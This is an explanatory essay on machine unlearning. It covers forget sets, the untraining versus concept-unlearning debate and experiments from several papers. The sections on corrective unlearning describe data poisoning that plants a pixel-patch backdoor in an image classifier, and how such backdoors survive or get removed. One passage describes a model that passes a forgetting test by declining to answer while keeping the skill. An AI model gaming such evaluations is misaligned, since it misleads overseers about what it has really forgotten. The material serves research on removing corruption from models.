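# Turning a Concept, a Style or a Field of Knowledge into Something a Model Can Be Made to Forget

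## What it means to ask a model to forget a concept

Machine unlearning is the study of procedures that make a trained AI model lose specified data, knowledge or behaviour. Almost all of these procedures take examples as input, such as documents or pictures. But people who want a model to forget something usually name a fictional character, a painter's style or the knowledge needed to make a weapon, so somebody has to choose examples to represent it.

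The target is what people name, in ordinary words, when they ask a model to forget something. Its intended scope is exactly what they mean by it. A proxy is anything measurable that stands in for the target, such as a set of examples, a list of names, an exam or a filter. If the proxy is too narrow, the model keeps part of the intended scope, which is under-forgetting. If it is too wide, the model loses things nobody wanted removed, which is over-forgetting. The same proxy can cause both if it is too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

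### Training, and the first deletion requests

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run text through it. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, and uses it to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over an enormous body of text, these shifts produce a model that writes fluent sentences and answers questions. Image generators learn in broadly the same way from captioned pictures, with a different loss.

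During training, each passage adjusts weights that countless other passages also adjust, so an engineer cannot delete a passage from the finished model the way a clerk deletes a customer's record from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, starts from this point. It adds that the collection of training documents does work like a database, and an engineer can remove a document from the collection, but only before training starts.

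European privacy law turned this into a practical problem. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. A company can comply if it stores the data in an orderly way. Google, for example, answered "right to be forgotten" requests by removing links from its search index, as Liu (2024) recounts in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. But nobody drafting such rules had deep learning in mind, and it is still disputed whether Article 17 also covers models trained on personal data. Researchers often assume that it does. Destroying a whole model because one contributor among thousands objects would be extreme, so they asked whether an algorithm could remove one person's contribution and leave the rest. Cao and Yang named the subject "machine unlearning" in 2015.

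The obvious way to remove some data's contribution to a model is to delete that data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers judge methods that need less computing against this new model, called the retrained reference, and many call it the gold standard. Retraining a large model takes a great deal of computing. Liu adds that working out what to delete can also take considerable work when the training text runs to a trillion words or word fragments.

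That second problem hardly arises when the request concerns one user's account, but it became serious as the requests changed. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning by December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Only 106 mentioned the European regulation or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Counting abstracts is a crude measure, but the result fits the broader change in requests. People now want models to forget copyrighted characters, toxic language and dangerous skills, and often have only a handful of examples to provide.

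### What the algorithm receives

Most practical methods start from the finished model and train it a little further with a changed goal. The operator supplies a forget set S, the examples that represent what should go, and a retain set R, the examples that represent what should stay. The usual objective has one term for each:

total loss(θ) = [average over x in S of forget-loss(x, θ)] + λ × [average over x in R of keep-loss(x, θ)]

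θ stands for the weights, and λ sets how much keeping counts relative to forgetting. The procedure changes θ to minimize the total. For the keep-loss, operators often use the ordinary training loss or a measure of how far the model's outputs on R have drifted from the original model's. Methods differ mostly in the forget-loss.

In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget-loss is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign. Each step therefore raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, so the model assigns a lower probability to the passages in S. The retain term counteracts the damage this does elsewhere.

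Gradient ascent does not retrace the steps of training, and the loss it increases has no upper limit. Suppose the original model gives the next word of a passage a probability of 0.9, and a model trained without the passage would give it 0.3, because the word is fairly natural there. Gradient ascent can push the probability past 0.3 to 0.001, which leaves the model worse on that passage than one that had never seen it. The lost probability also moves to other text. Li and colleagues (2025) found that it moved to paraphrases, so the model stopped producing the exact sentence but still produced its content.

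Unlearning only roughly approximates retraining, even when the forget set is an exact list of examples. Liu describes a 2023 competition in which entrants received a small model trained on photographs of faces, along with a list of the photographs to forget. Their algorithms had to produce 512 models that matched 512 secret ones retrained without those photographs. Retraining scored about 0.19 on the organisers' measure, the winning entry 0.12 and plain gradient ascent 0.06.

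Methods for making a model forget can have two different aims. Removal takes away the influence of training data on the model. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights still contain, and includes filters outside the model that block its outputs. Bogen and colleagues insist that neither can replace the other. A filter leaves the data in the model, and a model retrained without one person's phone number may still produce that number because it was trained on many others.

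The objective does not contain the target. The algorithm receives only S and R, so whatever the person meant by "forget this character" can affect the weights only through them.

### Three kinds of target

How hard it is to fill S depends on the kind of thing the target is. Bogen and colleagues distinguish three.

Observed information is data that appeared explicitly in the model's training set. One example is the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The number alone also counts, as does the set of all training examples that mention Susan.

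Latent information never appears in the training data, but a user can extract it from the model because of patterns the model has learned. If the training data includes one document in which Carlos is going to a birthday party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another in which Susan lives in Philadelphia, then the latent information is that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This inference could be false, since Carlos may attend by video call.

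Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that appear in the model as coherent abstractions, knowledge or skills. Examples include "Spiderman", Marie Curie, basketball, justice, toxicity, Cubism, gravity and mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues concede that the boundary between higher-order concepts and latent information is arbitrary. They see a spectrum with simple deductions at one end, and they set no cutoff.

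Removal works on observed information, because an engineer can find a document and leave it out. For other kinds of information, they write, there is "no obvious or appropriate way" to turn open-ended aims into tasks that an algorithm can carry out, because every boundary can be disputed. A narrow choice, such as all the copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man that anyone can find, leaves out pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. A wide one might include comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

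The claim that no translation is obvious seems clearly right. The stronger claim, that no translation is appropriate, is harder to accept as a general rule, because a translation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so it has to be judged case by case. The paper's discussion of privacy also suggests that the trouble begins earlier than the division into three kinds implies. If someone asks a company to delete every picture of them, it is unclear whether the request covers family photographs that include other people, or pictures in which they are walking past in the background. The scope is unclear even though these images are observed information, and each is a file that somebody could delete.

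### Two reference models

Even if the concept's boundary is clear, a request to forget it can mean two different things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines both.

If D is the training data and A is the training procedure, then A(D) is the original model. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the forget set S and the training data D, and returns a new model U(A(D), S, D).

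*Untraining* succeeds when U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S), the model trained on everything except S.

*Concept unlearning* succeeds when the unlearned model, U(A(D), S, D), is indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), the model trained on D without S_full. Here S_full is the set of all examples in D that express the concept, and S is a part of that set.

Triantafillou and colleagues call the second "unlearning". "Indistinguishable" refers to distributions because the starting weights and the order of the data vary randomly, so two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. The standard definition of indistinguishability for untraining comes from the mathematics of privacy. For any set W of possible weights, the probability that U's output lands in W may be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model's weights do, plus δ, and the same must hold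 with U's output and the retrained model exchanged. When ε and δ are small, hardly any test could tell the two procedures apart. For concept unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues leave the measure of closeness open and call their definition a sketch.

Untraining and concept unlearning produce different results when a model generalises. In their illustration, a model classifies shapes, and the forget set holds one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because the remaining data contain many others. It misclassifies the star because few stars remain. Unlearning the concept "circle or star" would instead make it misclassify all circles and stars.

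A memorisation score, due to Feldman (2020), makes this measurable. For a training example x it is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained with x gets x right] − Pr[a model trained without x gets x right].

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model trained on it may well answer "chair", and a model not trained on it almost never will, so the score, which is the difference between those two probabilities, is close to 1. For an ordinary cat with the right label, both probabilities are high and the score is close to 0. If a forget set contains only ordinary cats, untraining them correctly leaves the model almost exactly as it is, since retraining without them would change very little. Unlearning the concept of a cat from the same pictures would require a large change.

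Tests that suit one aim can therefore mislead about the other. In a membership inference attack, an investigator tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. If the attack fails on every example in S, that is decent evidence of untraining but no evidence that the concept is gone. Triantafillou and colleagues interpret the paraphrase finding of Li and colleagues in the same way. They suggest that gradient ascent may have untrained one sentence fairly well, but the researchers were disappointed because they had wanted to remove the knowledge behind it.

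### One hundred passages, two concepts

When S equals S_full, the two definitions coincide. When S is smaller, it does not determine which concept S_full belongs to. Triantafillou and colleagues mention this briefly, but it has many consequences, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

A novelist's estate asks a company to make its model forget Ines Varga, a harbour detective who appears in a series of novels. The estate sends 100 passages copied from the novels, all featuring Varga. She appears in 1,000 of the one million passages in the training data, of which 600 are from the novels and 400 are from reviews, interviews and fan fiction. The novels contain 2,500 passages in total, including 1,900 that she does not appear in.

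The 100 passages are an equally fair sample of "the character Ines Varga" and "the text of the Varga novels". Each interpretation has its own full example set and reference model.

| What the reference model never saw | Passages deleted | Varga passages left | Novel passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 supplied passages (untraining) | 100 | 900 | 2,400 |
| The character, wherever she appears | 1,000 | 0 | 1,900 |
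| The novels | 2,500 | 400 | 0 |

Suppose the estate meant the character but the algorithm generalised to the novels. The model then keeps what it learned from 400 passages about Varga (under-forgetting) and loses what it learned from 1,900 passages about other people and places (over-forgetting). If the estate meant the novels and the algorithm generalised to the character, the model under-forgets 1,900 passages and over-forgets 400. No one could have detected either mistake from the 100 passages.

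The data has 2^999,900 different subsets that contain those 100 passages. Nearly all are random assortments that nobody would call a concept, but many match recognisable ones, such as women detectives, harbour towns or this novelist's prose. Each further passage labelled as in or out halves the count. Putting a single piece of fan fiction in S would rule out the reading "text of the novels", and so would putting a single Varga-free page of the novels in R. The concept must include everything in the forget set and exclude everything in the retain set. For passages in neither set, the outcome depends on how the algorithm generalises, which the estate has not specified and the company may not know.

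Learning from examples has the same gap. A child who sees three spaniels could take "dog" to mean spaniel. Someone who trains a classifier can test it on new examples with known labels, but the equivalent test here requires someone to have decided what belongs to S_full. Even the figure of 1,000 depends on such decisions, including whether to count a passage that mentions only "the detective" or a pastiche that gives her another name.

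Triantafillou and colleagues' open questions include how large S must be relative to S_full, and when an operator should search for more examples rather than rely on the algorithm to generalise. Early signs are discouraging, since methods built for untraining fail badly when the operator has found only some of the corrupted training data.

### Where the retrained reference runs out

Some abilities have no full example set, even in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of things in an image. Nearly every photograph contains edges that a vision model can learn from, so deleting all the data that teach the skill would mean deleting nearly everything. A model trained on what was left could not serve as a reference for an otherwise normal model that lacks edge detection. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore place such abilities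 outside their definition. Mathematical reasoning, which Bogen and colleagues count among the higher-order concepts, seems to be a similar case. Ines Varga is an easier case, because a reader could sort through a million passages and pick out the relevant ones, though some would be open to dispute.

Another problem, especially for large language models, is that researchers often have not seen the training data, so the passages in a forget set may not have been in D. Triantafillou and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest widening the definition to allow for it. In these cases, researchers can describe A(D∖S_full) but cannot build it.

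Even where the reference exists, it may not be what the person asking had in mind. A model trained without any passage about Varga could still write a convincing scene about her if a user described her in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues named this effect "ununlearning". It is also impossible to know beforehand how such a model would behave. Liu asks how a language model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. It might output "I don't know" or a made-up career, and either would satisfy the definition if the retrained model did the same.

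### Moving the data away from a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, a paper that appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, do without the retrained reference. They treat the unwanted domain as a probability distribution p₁, the domain to keep as another distribution p₂, and ask which data to delete so that the distribution p of the edited data satisfies

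KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over samples from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as p gives less probability to what q often produces. So α is the minimum distance from the unwanted domain that the operator will accept, and ε is the maximum damage to the rest.

For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues derive the best trade-off exactly:

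ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α at least as large as KL(p₁‖p₂).

If the two domains start at a divergence of 2, deleting every unwanted sample leaves p equal to p₂, which gives α = 2 and ε = 0. An operator who accepts ε = 0.1 can reach an α of about 3. The data are then further from the unwanted domain than data that never contained any of it. A definition based on retraining does not include this goal.

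In practice, the appeal is deleting less data. Their basic method scores each unwanted sample by its distance from the average of the retained data and deletes the most distant first, on the reasoning that these pull the data most towards the unwanted domain. They tried variants on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, with cats as the unwanted domain, and retrained a classifier after each round of deletion. Halving the classifier's accuracy on cats required deleting 50% of the cat pictures, compared with 80% when they deleted at random. Accuracy on the other nine classes changed by less than 0.03. The saving was smaller for online comments containing profanity, where they had to delete 85% of the comments, instead of all of them, to halve the classifier's success rate.

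Half is a generous threshold. A classifier trained without any cats would score close to zero on them, so a model that meets the threshold can still recognize cats quite well. That may be enough for someone who wants less of something in a model, but it would hardly satisfy an estate that wants a character removed completely.

The framework also assumes that a keyword search, a classifier or human annotators have already identified the unwanted samples, as Allouah and colleagues acknowledge. For the comments they used a list of swear words, so a vicious comment in clean language counts as data to keep. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), which uses the same framework, divides the process into three steps: detecting samples that belong to the domain, selecting which of them to delete, and updating the model. The mathematics concerns the second step. The first determines what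 belongs to the domain, and the paper warns that finding all of it can be a hard problem in its own right.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would exclude requests to forget concepts from the field. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only producing a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Most of what researchers publish as machine unlearning would then need another name. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression. They class other methods as editing if they overwrite an answer with a different one, obfuscation if they scramble the model's internal activity on certain topics, or refusal training.

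They base this on the ambiguity of the requests. "Forget Stephen King" might refer to his life, his books, quotations from the books or the films others made from them. Forgetting that Paris is the capital of France might or might not include forgetting that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. No amount of training data can settle such questions, because the person asking is choosing a policy for what the model should do.

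Second, if a test counts every failure to answer as forgetting, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, even though a retrained model would often answer partly right. Such a test can also pass a model that has forgotten too little. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems, and later has to make the model forget them. A model that declines those problems would pass a simple test while keeping the general skill it gained from the solutions. The retraining standard requires removing that skill too, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it.

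They answer several objections. They accept that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check one deletion, but they want researchers to either name the substitute they used or make a weaker claim. They agree that not answering is often enough when the only worry is that users will see the material. They also consider it a reasonable compromise for the field to keep the broad word and add qualifiers, provided each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline to test it against.

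Two position papers from the same year define "unlearning" in opposite ways. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word for deleting the influence of given data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing concepts. The broad sense is probably too well established for either group to narrow it, and "untraining" and "concept unlearning" already serve as the kind of qualifiers that Yoon and colleagues would tolerate. The two groups agree more than their vocabulary suggests. If the estate and the company can agree on a list of the 1,000 Varga passages, that list is a precisely specified forget set, and both definitions lead to the same retrained model. The groups differ when no such list exists. Triantafillou and colleagues still see a well-defined goal that the algorithm has to reach by generalising, while Yoon and colleagues see a policy that somebody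 has yet to write. Yoon and colleagues' description seems more accurate for the Varga request as it arrived, with 100 passages and a name, because there are two possible goals until someone chooses between forgetting the character and forgetting the novels.

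## Image classifiers in which the right answer is known

The passages about a character such as Ines Varga are hard to count in a language model's training data. This difficulty doesn't arise with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, because every picture in their training data is already labeled. An experimenter can therefore collect the full example set, give the algorithm only part of it as the forget set, and build the retrained reference for comparison.

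### Corrupted pictures, some of them found

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, ran such an experiment with tampered training data. They imagine a developer who has already trained a model when it emerges that somebody corrupted some of the pictures. Checking every picture would cost too much, so the developer checks a random sample and finds a fraction of the corrupted ones:

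γ = |S| / |S_full|

S_full is the set of all corrupted pictures, and S, the forget set, contains the ones the developer found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the fraction found, while Goel and colleagues use α. The Varga estate, with 100 passages out of 1,000, had a γ of 0.1.

When γ is below 1, retraining without S is no longer the gold standard, because the corrupted pictures that nobody found are still in the retain set and the new model learns from them. Retraining then achieves perfect untraining but fails at concept unlearning. Goel and colleagues argue that this problem differs from a privacy request, in which the data to delete are known and the difficulty is removing their influence with little compute. A developer with a partial list also has to infer the rest from a sample, and results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible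 when the sample is small and the manipulation is well hidden.

They tested two kinds of corruption. For poisoning, they took 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of each, and relabelled them all "airplane". A model trained on these data learns a backdoor, so it labels any picture with the white patch as an airplane. For interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 pictures in all. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-100, a companion collection with 100 classes, where they confused maples with oaks. Because they knew the correct label in each case (a frog with a white patch should be labelled a frog), they could measure accuracy on new pictures of the affected kind as well as on everything else.

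They varied γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and compared five methods:

- retraining without S
- fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on the retain set
- Scrub, which pushes the model's outputs on S away from the original ones and holds the other outputs in place
- Bad Teacher, which trains the model to give random outputs on S
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which estimates how much each weight matters for S compared with the retain set, and shrinks the weights for which that ratio is unusually high

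Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned pictures. At γ = 0.7, the 150 remaining poisoned pictures among almost 50,000 kept it working. Retraining reduced the confusion between cats and dogs steadily more as γ rose. SSD removed the backdoor at γ = 0.1, using only 50 examples, but it lowered accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 pictures by about nine percentage points and had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. No method dealt well with both corruptions when γ was 0.8 or less.

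SSD's uneven record seems to come from how the network stores each corruption. In the poisoned model, a few weights mattered up to 800 times as much for the forget set as for the retain set, while in the confused model no weight mattered even 200 times as much. A backdoor that depends on a few weights is easy to remove, but the confusion between cats and dogs is probably spread over many weights that the model also needs for other things.

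Goel and colleagues then poisoned PCam, a collection of lymph node scans labelled either tumour or no tumour. Scrub, which had done poorly against the CIFAR backdoor, did well here at low γ. When there are only two labels, moving a model away from the wrong one moves it to the right one. CIFAR's ten labels leave nine others to choose from, and there is no fixed list of alternatives when a language model is asked about a person it should have forgotten.

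### How regular the corruption is

A second property of the data helps explain why leftover examples did so much harm in one experiment and less in the other. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call it regularity. A corruption is regular if the corrupted pictures share a pattern that a model can learn from some of them and apply to the others. Schoepf and colleagues recommend measuring regularity with Jiang and colleagues' (2020) consistency score, which is how often models trained on random subsets of the corrupted data predict the label of a corrupted picture outside their subset.

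The experiments covered three levels of regularity: random label errors (low), swapped cats and dogs (medium), and the backdoor (high). If a developer misses some random errors, the retrained model may memorise those wrong labels, but the errors don't spread to other pictures. If the developer misses some poisoned pictures, the model learns the rule "white patch means airplane" and applies it to every picture with the patch. A fictional character presumably belongs near the high end, because passages about her help a model predict other passages about her. Missed examples would then matter more in a request to forget a character than in a search for scattered errors.

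Each earlier method worked only for some combinations of γ and regularity. Scrub and retraining need γ close to 1. Potion, a successor of SSD, removes backdoors when given a small forget set but ruins the model when the errors are random, because no small group of weights holds them. Example-tied dropout reserves some neurons for particular pictures during training and switches them off afterwards. This removes random errors, which end up in the reserved neurons, but the backdoor remains in the neurons that all pictures share.

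REM attempts to cover the whole space. Any repair on contaminated data will teach the model the corruption again, so the method tries to control where in the network that happens. The operator first adds new neurons with random weights to the trained network, then removes the corruption from the original part using only the pictures in S. The removal uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. It also lowers general accuracy, so the operator then trains on all the data, including the corrupted pictures. During this repair, every picture passes through the whole original network and a random selection of the new neurons. Each picture has its own selection, except that the pictures in S all share one. Those shared neurons learn the corruption strongly and become a channel for it, while continued NPO keeps it out of the original part. Removal and repair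 alternate for several epochs (passes through the data), and then the operator deletes the new neurons.

In one run with the backdoor and γ = 0.5, the original part gave the corrupted label for 99% of the poisoned pictures at first and for about 10% after five epochs, which is chance level for ten classes. The table gives averages for a standard image network on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 corrupted pictures, all three levels of regularity and ten values of γ from 0.1 to 1. The last column averages the product of the two accuracies, so a method that fixes the corruption but ruins the model scores poorly.

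| Method | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (true labels) | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| Retraining without S | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Scrub | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

Gradient ascent, which Goel and colleagues had left out, beats retraining here on average, but it fails in whole regions. REM did not fail in any region. REM's lead was smaller with a different kind of network on photographs of house numbers, where it scored 73.3 against 67.1 for gradient ascent. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, the score fell only from 73.4 to 69.8, so most of the improvement over NPO alone came from having a repair step at all. Redirection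 therefore looks like a useful addition, though they describe it as essential.

REM still needs the original training data and some real examples of the corruption. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method that does not need the training data, but the operator has to corrupt a separate set of pictures in the same way, so they must know what the corruption was.

### Class labels and target concepts

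In all these experiments, the forget set is a representative sample of the target. But a person making a request may supply one kind of example and mean something wider, or may draw a distinction that the model's labels do not include. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) separates the labels of the forget set, the labels the model outputs, and the target, all of which earlier experiments had treated as the same.

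Their main example uses CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "people" consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The forget set is always the pictures of boys and girls.

| Case | Labels the model outputs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes | Boys and girls |
| Target mismatch | 100 classes | People |
| Model mismatch | 20 superclasses | Boys and girls |
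| Data mismatch | 20 superclasses | People |

In the target mismatch and the data mismatch, pictures of babies, men and women belong to the target but are left unmarked in the remaining data. In the model mismatch, the forget set is complete, but the model uses the same label for the people it should forget and the people it should keep.

The score that indicates successful forgetting therefore differs from case to case. In the all-matched case, the retrained reference scores 0% on boys and girls because none of its training data had those labels, though it may still distinguish children from adults and give the children another label. In the model mismatch, the reference labels 88% of boys and girls correctly, since the correct label is "people" and it learned what people look like from babies, men and women. An algorithm that reduced this figure to zero would be over-forgetting.

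Zhu and colleagues' method, TARget-aware Forgetting (TARF), relies on a regularity they observed during gradient ascent. When they raised the loss on the forget set, the loss also rose on other pictures, and it rose most on those that the network represents in a similar way internally. They call this "representation gravity" and use it to search for the part of the target that nobody supplied. The objective is

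total loss = k(t) × [−average loss over S] + average over the remaining data of [τ(x) × loss(x)].

The weight k(t) sets the strength of the gradient ascent at time t, and τ(x) is 1 if the algorithm should keep training on picture x and 0 if not. The procedure for the target mismatch is as follows.

1. Record the original model's accuracy on each class.
2. Run gradient ascent on boys and girls alone for a short time, with τ = 0 for everything else.
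3. Measure how far accuracy has fallen on each of the other classes. Treat the three classes with the largest falls as hidden parts of the target and leave their τ at 0. Set τ to 1 for the rest.
4. Continue gradient ascent on boys and girls with a shrinking k(t), while training normally on the pictures with τ = 1. Doing both at once separates representations that overlap, which the model mismatch requires most.
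5. Once k(t) reaches zero, train only on the pictures with τ = 1, to repair excess damage and bring the model closer to the retrained reference.

If the search succeeds, it identifies baby, man and woman as the hidden classes. TARF then stops training on them and lets the model forget them as its weights change, without applying gradient ascent to them. When Zhu and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the hidden classes as well, the model forgot them about equally well but lost more accuracy elsewhere.

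To compare methods, they measured accuracy on the target, the retained training pictures and the test pictures, along with the result of a membership inference attack. The gap is the average difference from the retrained reference across these four measures, in percentage points, so lower is better. The CIFAR-10 runs follow the same design, with "automobile" as the forget set and "vehicle" (automobiles and trucks) as the wider target.

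| Case | Fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Gradient ascent, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | TARF, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 1.5 / 2.0 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Target mismatch | 28.9 / 26.2 | 9.0 / 21.2 | 0.4 / 1.1 |
| Model mismatch | 6.3 / 5.1 | 39.2 / 45.4 | 2.4 / 2.5 |
| Data mismatch | 43.3 / 48.2 | 2.8 / 6.6 | 1.6 / 0.8 |

Fine-tuning forgets too little when part of the target is not identified, because it trains on that part. In the CIFAR-100 target mismatch experiment, the model still had 59% accuracy on people after fine-tuning, close to the 60% expected if it had lost two of the five classes of people and kept the other three.

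The figures for gradient ascent are more revealing. It receives only a model and a forget set, and in the model mismatch and the data mismatch these are identical: a model with 20 labels, and pictures of boys and girls. So it does much the same thing in both cases, and accuracy on the target ends up at 7 or 8%. If the target was people, this is nearly right, and the gap is 2.8. If the target was boys and girls, the same behaviour is badly wrong, and the gap is 39.2.

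TARF gets both cases right because the operator supplies more information. In the target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues assume that the operator knows how many hidden classes belong to the target. They also choose settings by case. On CIFAR-100, k starts at 0.5 in the model mismatch and at 0.05 in the other three cases. To choose between those settings, the operator must already know whether the request was for boys and girls or for people.

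### Concepts without a label

Labels let researchers tell whether unlearning failed because of the algorithm or because of an incomplete request. Retraining deletes the forget set perfectly, so when a backdoor survives retraining at γ = 0.7, the incomplete forget set must be the cause. If an estate complained that its character had survived unlearning, neither it nor the company could find the cause this way, because neither would know γ.

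The partial forget sets in these experiments are also easier than real ones. Goel and colleagues draw S at random from S_full, so even 50 poisoned pictures are representative of the other 450. The estate took all its passages from the novels, and however many it took, they would not represent the reviews or the fan fiction. Goel and colleagues also leave out forget sets that contain clean examples by mistake, and Zhu and colleagues dismiss as impractical any request whose forget set is wider than its target. With text, forget sets usually do include material beyond the target. A page about Ines Varga also describes a harbour, a storm and several other people, whereas a CIFAR picture has only one label.

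TARF's search also assumes that the network represents the members of a concept similarly. This holds for the superclass "people", but Zhu and colleagues found that it fails for some other official superclasses. "Aquatic mammals" and "fish" are hard to separate, which is unsurprising because the first includes dolphins and whales and the second includes sharks. After gradient ascent on two classes from such a superclass, some of its other classes were not among the ten whose accuracy changed most. The search relies on similarity within the network, which differs here from a biologist's categories.

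Even the tidy labels are partly arbitrary. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two superclasses, "vehicles 1", which includes buses and trains, and "vehicles 2", which includes streetcars, tanks and lawn-mowers. CIFAR-10 has no official superclasses, so Zhu and colleagues grouped its classes by hand into five pairs based on similarity, one of which puts horses with ships. These groupings are good enough for testing an algorithm, because an experimenter can choose any set of classes as the target and retrain the model without it. But a person who asked a company to remove "vehicles" from a model would not mean either of CIFAR-100's two groups.

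Zhu and colleagues also used a version of TARF to try to make Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, forget a fish (the tench) and a dog breed (the English springer). They showed sample pictures from before and after unlearning, but did not report how much the results differed from a retrained model's.

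## The Harry Potter books

The seven Harry Potter novels seem easy to target because they are a definite list of documents. An engineer who held the training data could remove them and train a reference model on the rest, as the experimenters did with labelled pictures. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to approximate that reference model with little computation. They worked on Llama-2-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights that Meta had recently released. Their work took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 that Meta used to train the model.

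Eldan and Russinovich did not have Meta's training data, though they cite reports that it included Books3, a pirated collection that contains the novels. Their forget set combined the text of the books, at 2.1 million tokens (words or word fragments), with a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them. The synthetic text, which Llama had never trained on, made up about a third of the forget set.

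### Generic predictions

Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent for two reasons. First, when Harry introduces himself, the word after "My name is" is "Harry", and raising the loss on that word would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" more than its knowledge of the novels. Second, the original model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", so lowering the probability of "Ron" mostly raises that of "Hermione".

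They wanted to replace each such word with a harmless "generic prediction", the word that a model never trained on the books would have predicted next. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

The first way starts by training the model further on the forget set. This produces a reinforced model, which drifts towards Harry Potter at the slightest excuse and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Words that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original are probably tied to the books. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that a language model computes for every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. The formula is

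v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each v is a list of logits, and "baseline" means the original model. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose above the baseline. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

Subtraction fails where the original model already gives one word nearly all the probability, because further training hardly raises that word's score. It can also backfire if, for example, the original model scores "Ron" slightly above "Hermione" but the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, scores "Hermione" higher. The formula can then leave "Ron" further ahead than before.

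The second way uses a dictionary. The researchers gave random passages to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books along with plain replacements. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They then used it to translate each passage and recorded what the original model predicted at each point. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, and merely making the model treat "Harry" as "Jon" would have left the knowledge intact under another name.

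In the combined method, v_baseline comes from the translated passage and v_reinforced from the original. The phrase "Harry Potter studies" illustrates this with invented scores.

| Next word | Original model after "Jon studies" | Reinforced model after "Harry Potter studies" | Gain | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | −27.0 |
| the | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| law | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
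| at | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

"The" has the highest generic score, so it becomes the label. "At" drops from second place to third because its score gained half a point, perhaps from "at Hogwarts", and α multiplied that gain by five. The final step fine-tunes the original model on the untouched phrase, "Harry Potter studies", with "the" as the correct next word. In the actual run, the probability of "magic" after this phrase fell from 22% to about zero over 120 steps of fine-tuning, while "the" rose from 9% to 57% and "at" fell from 17% to 9%.

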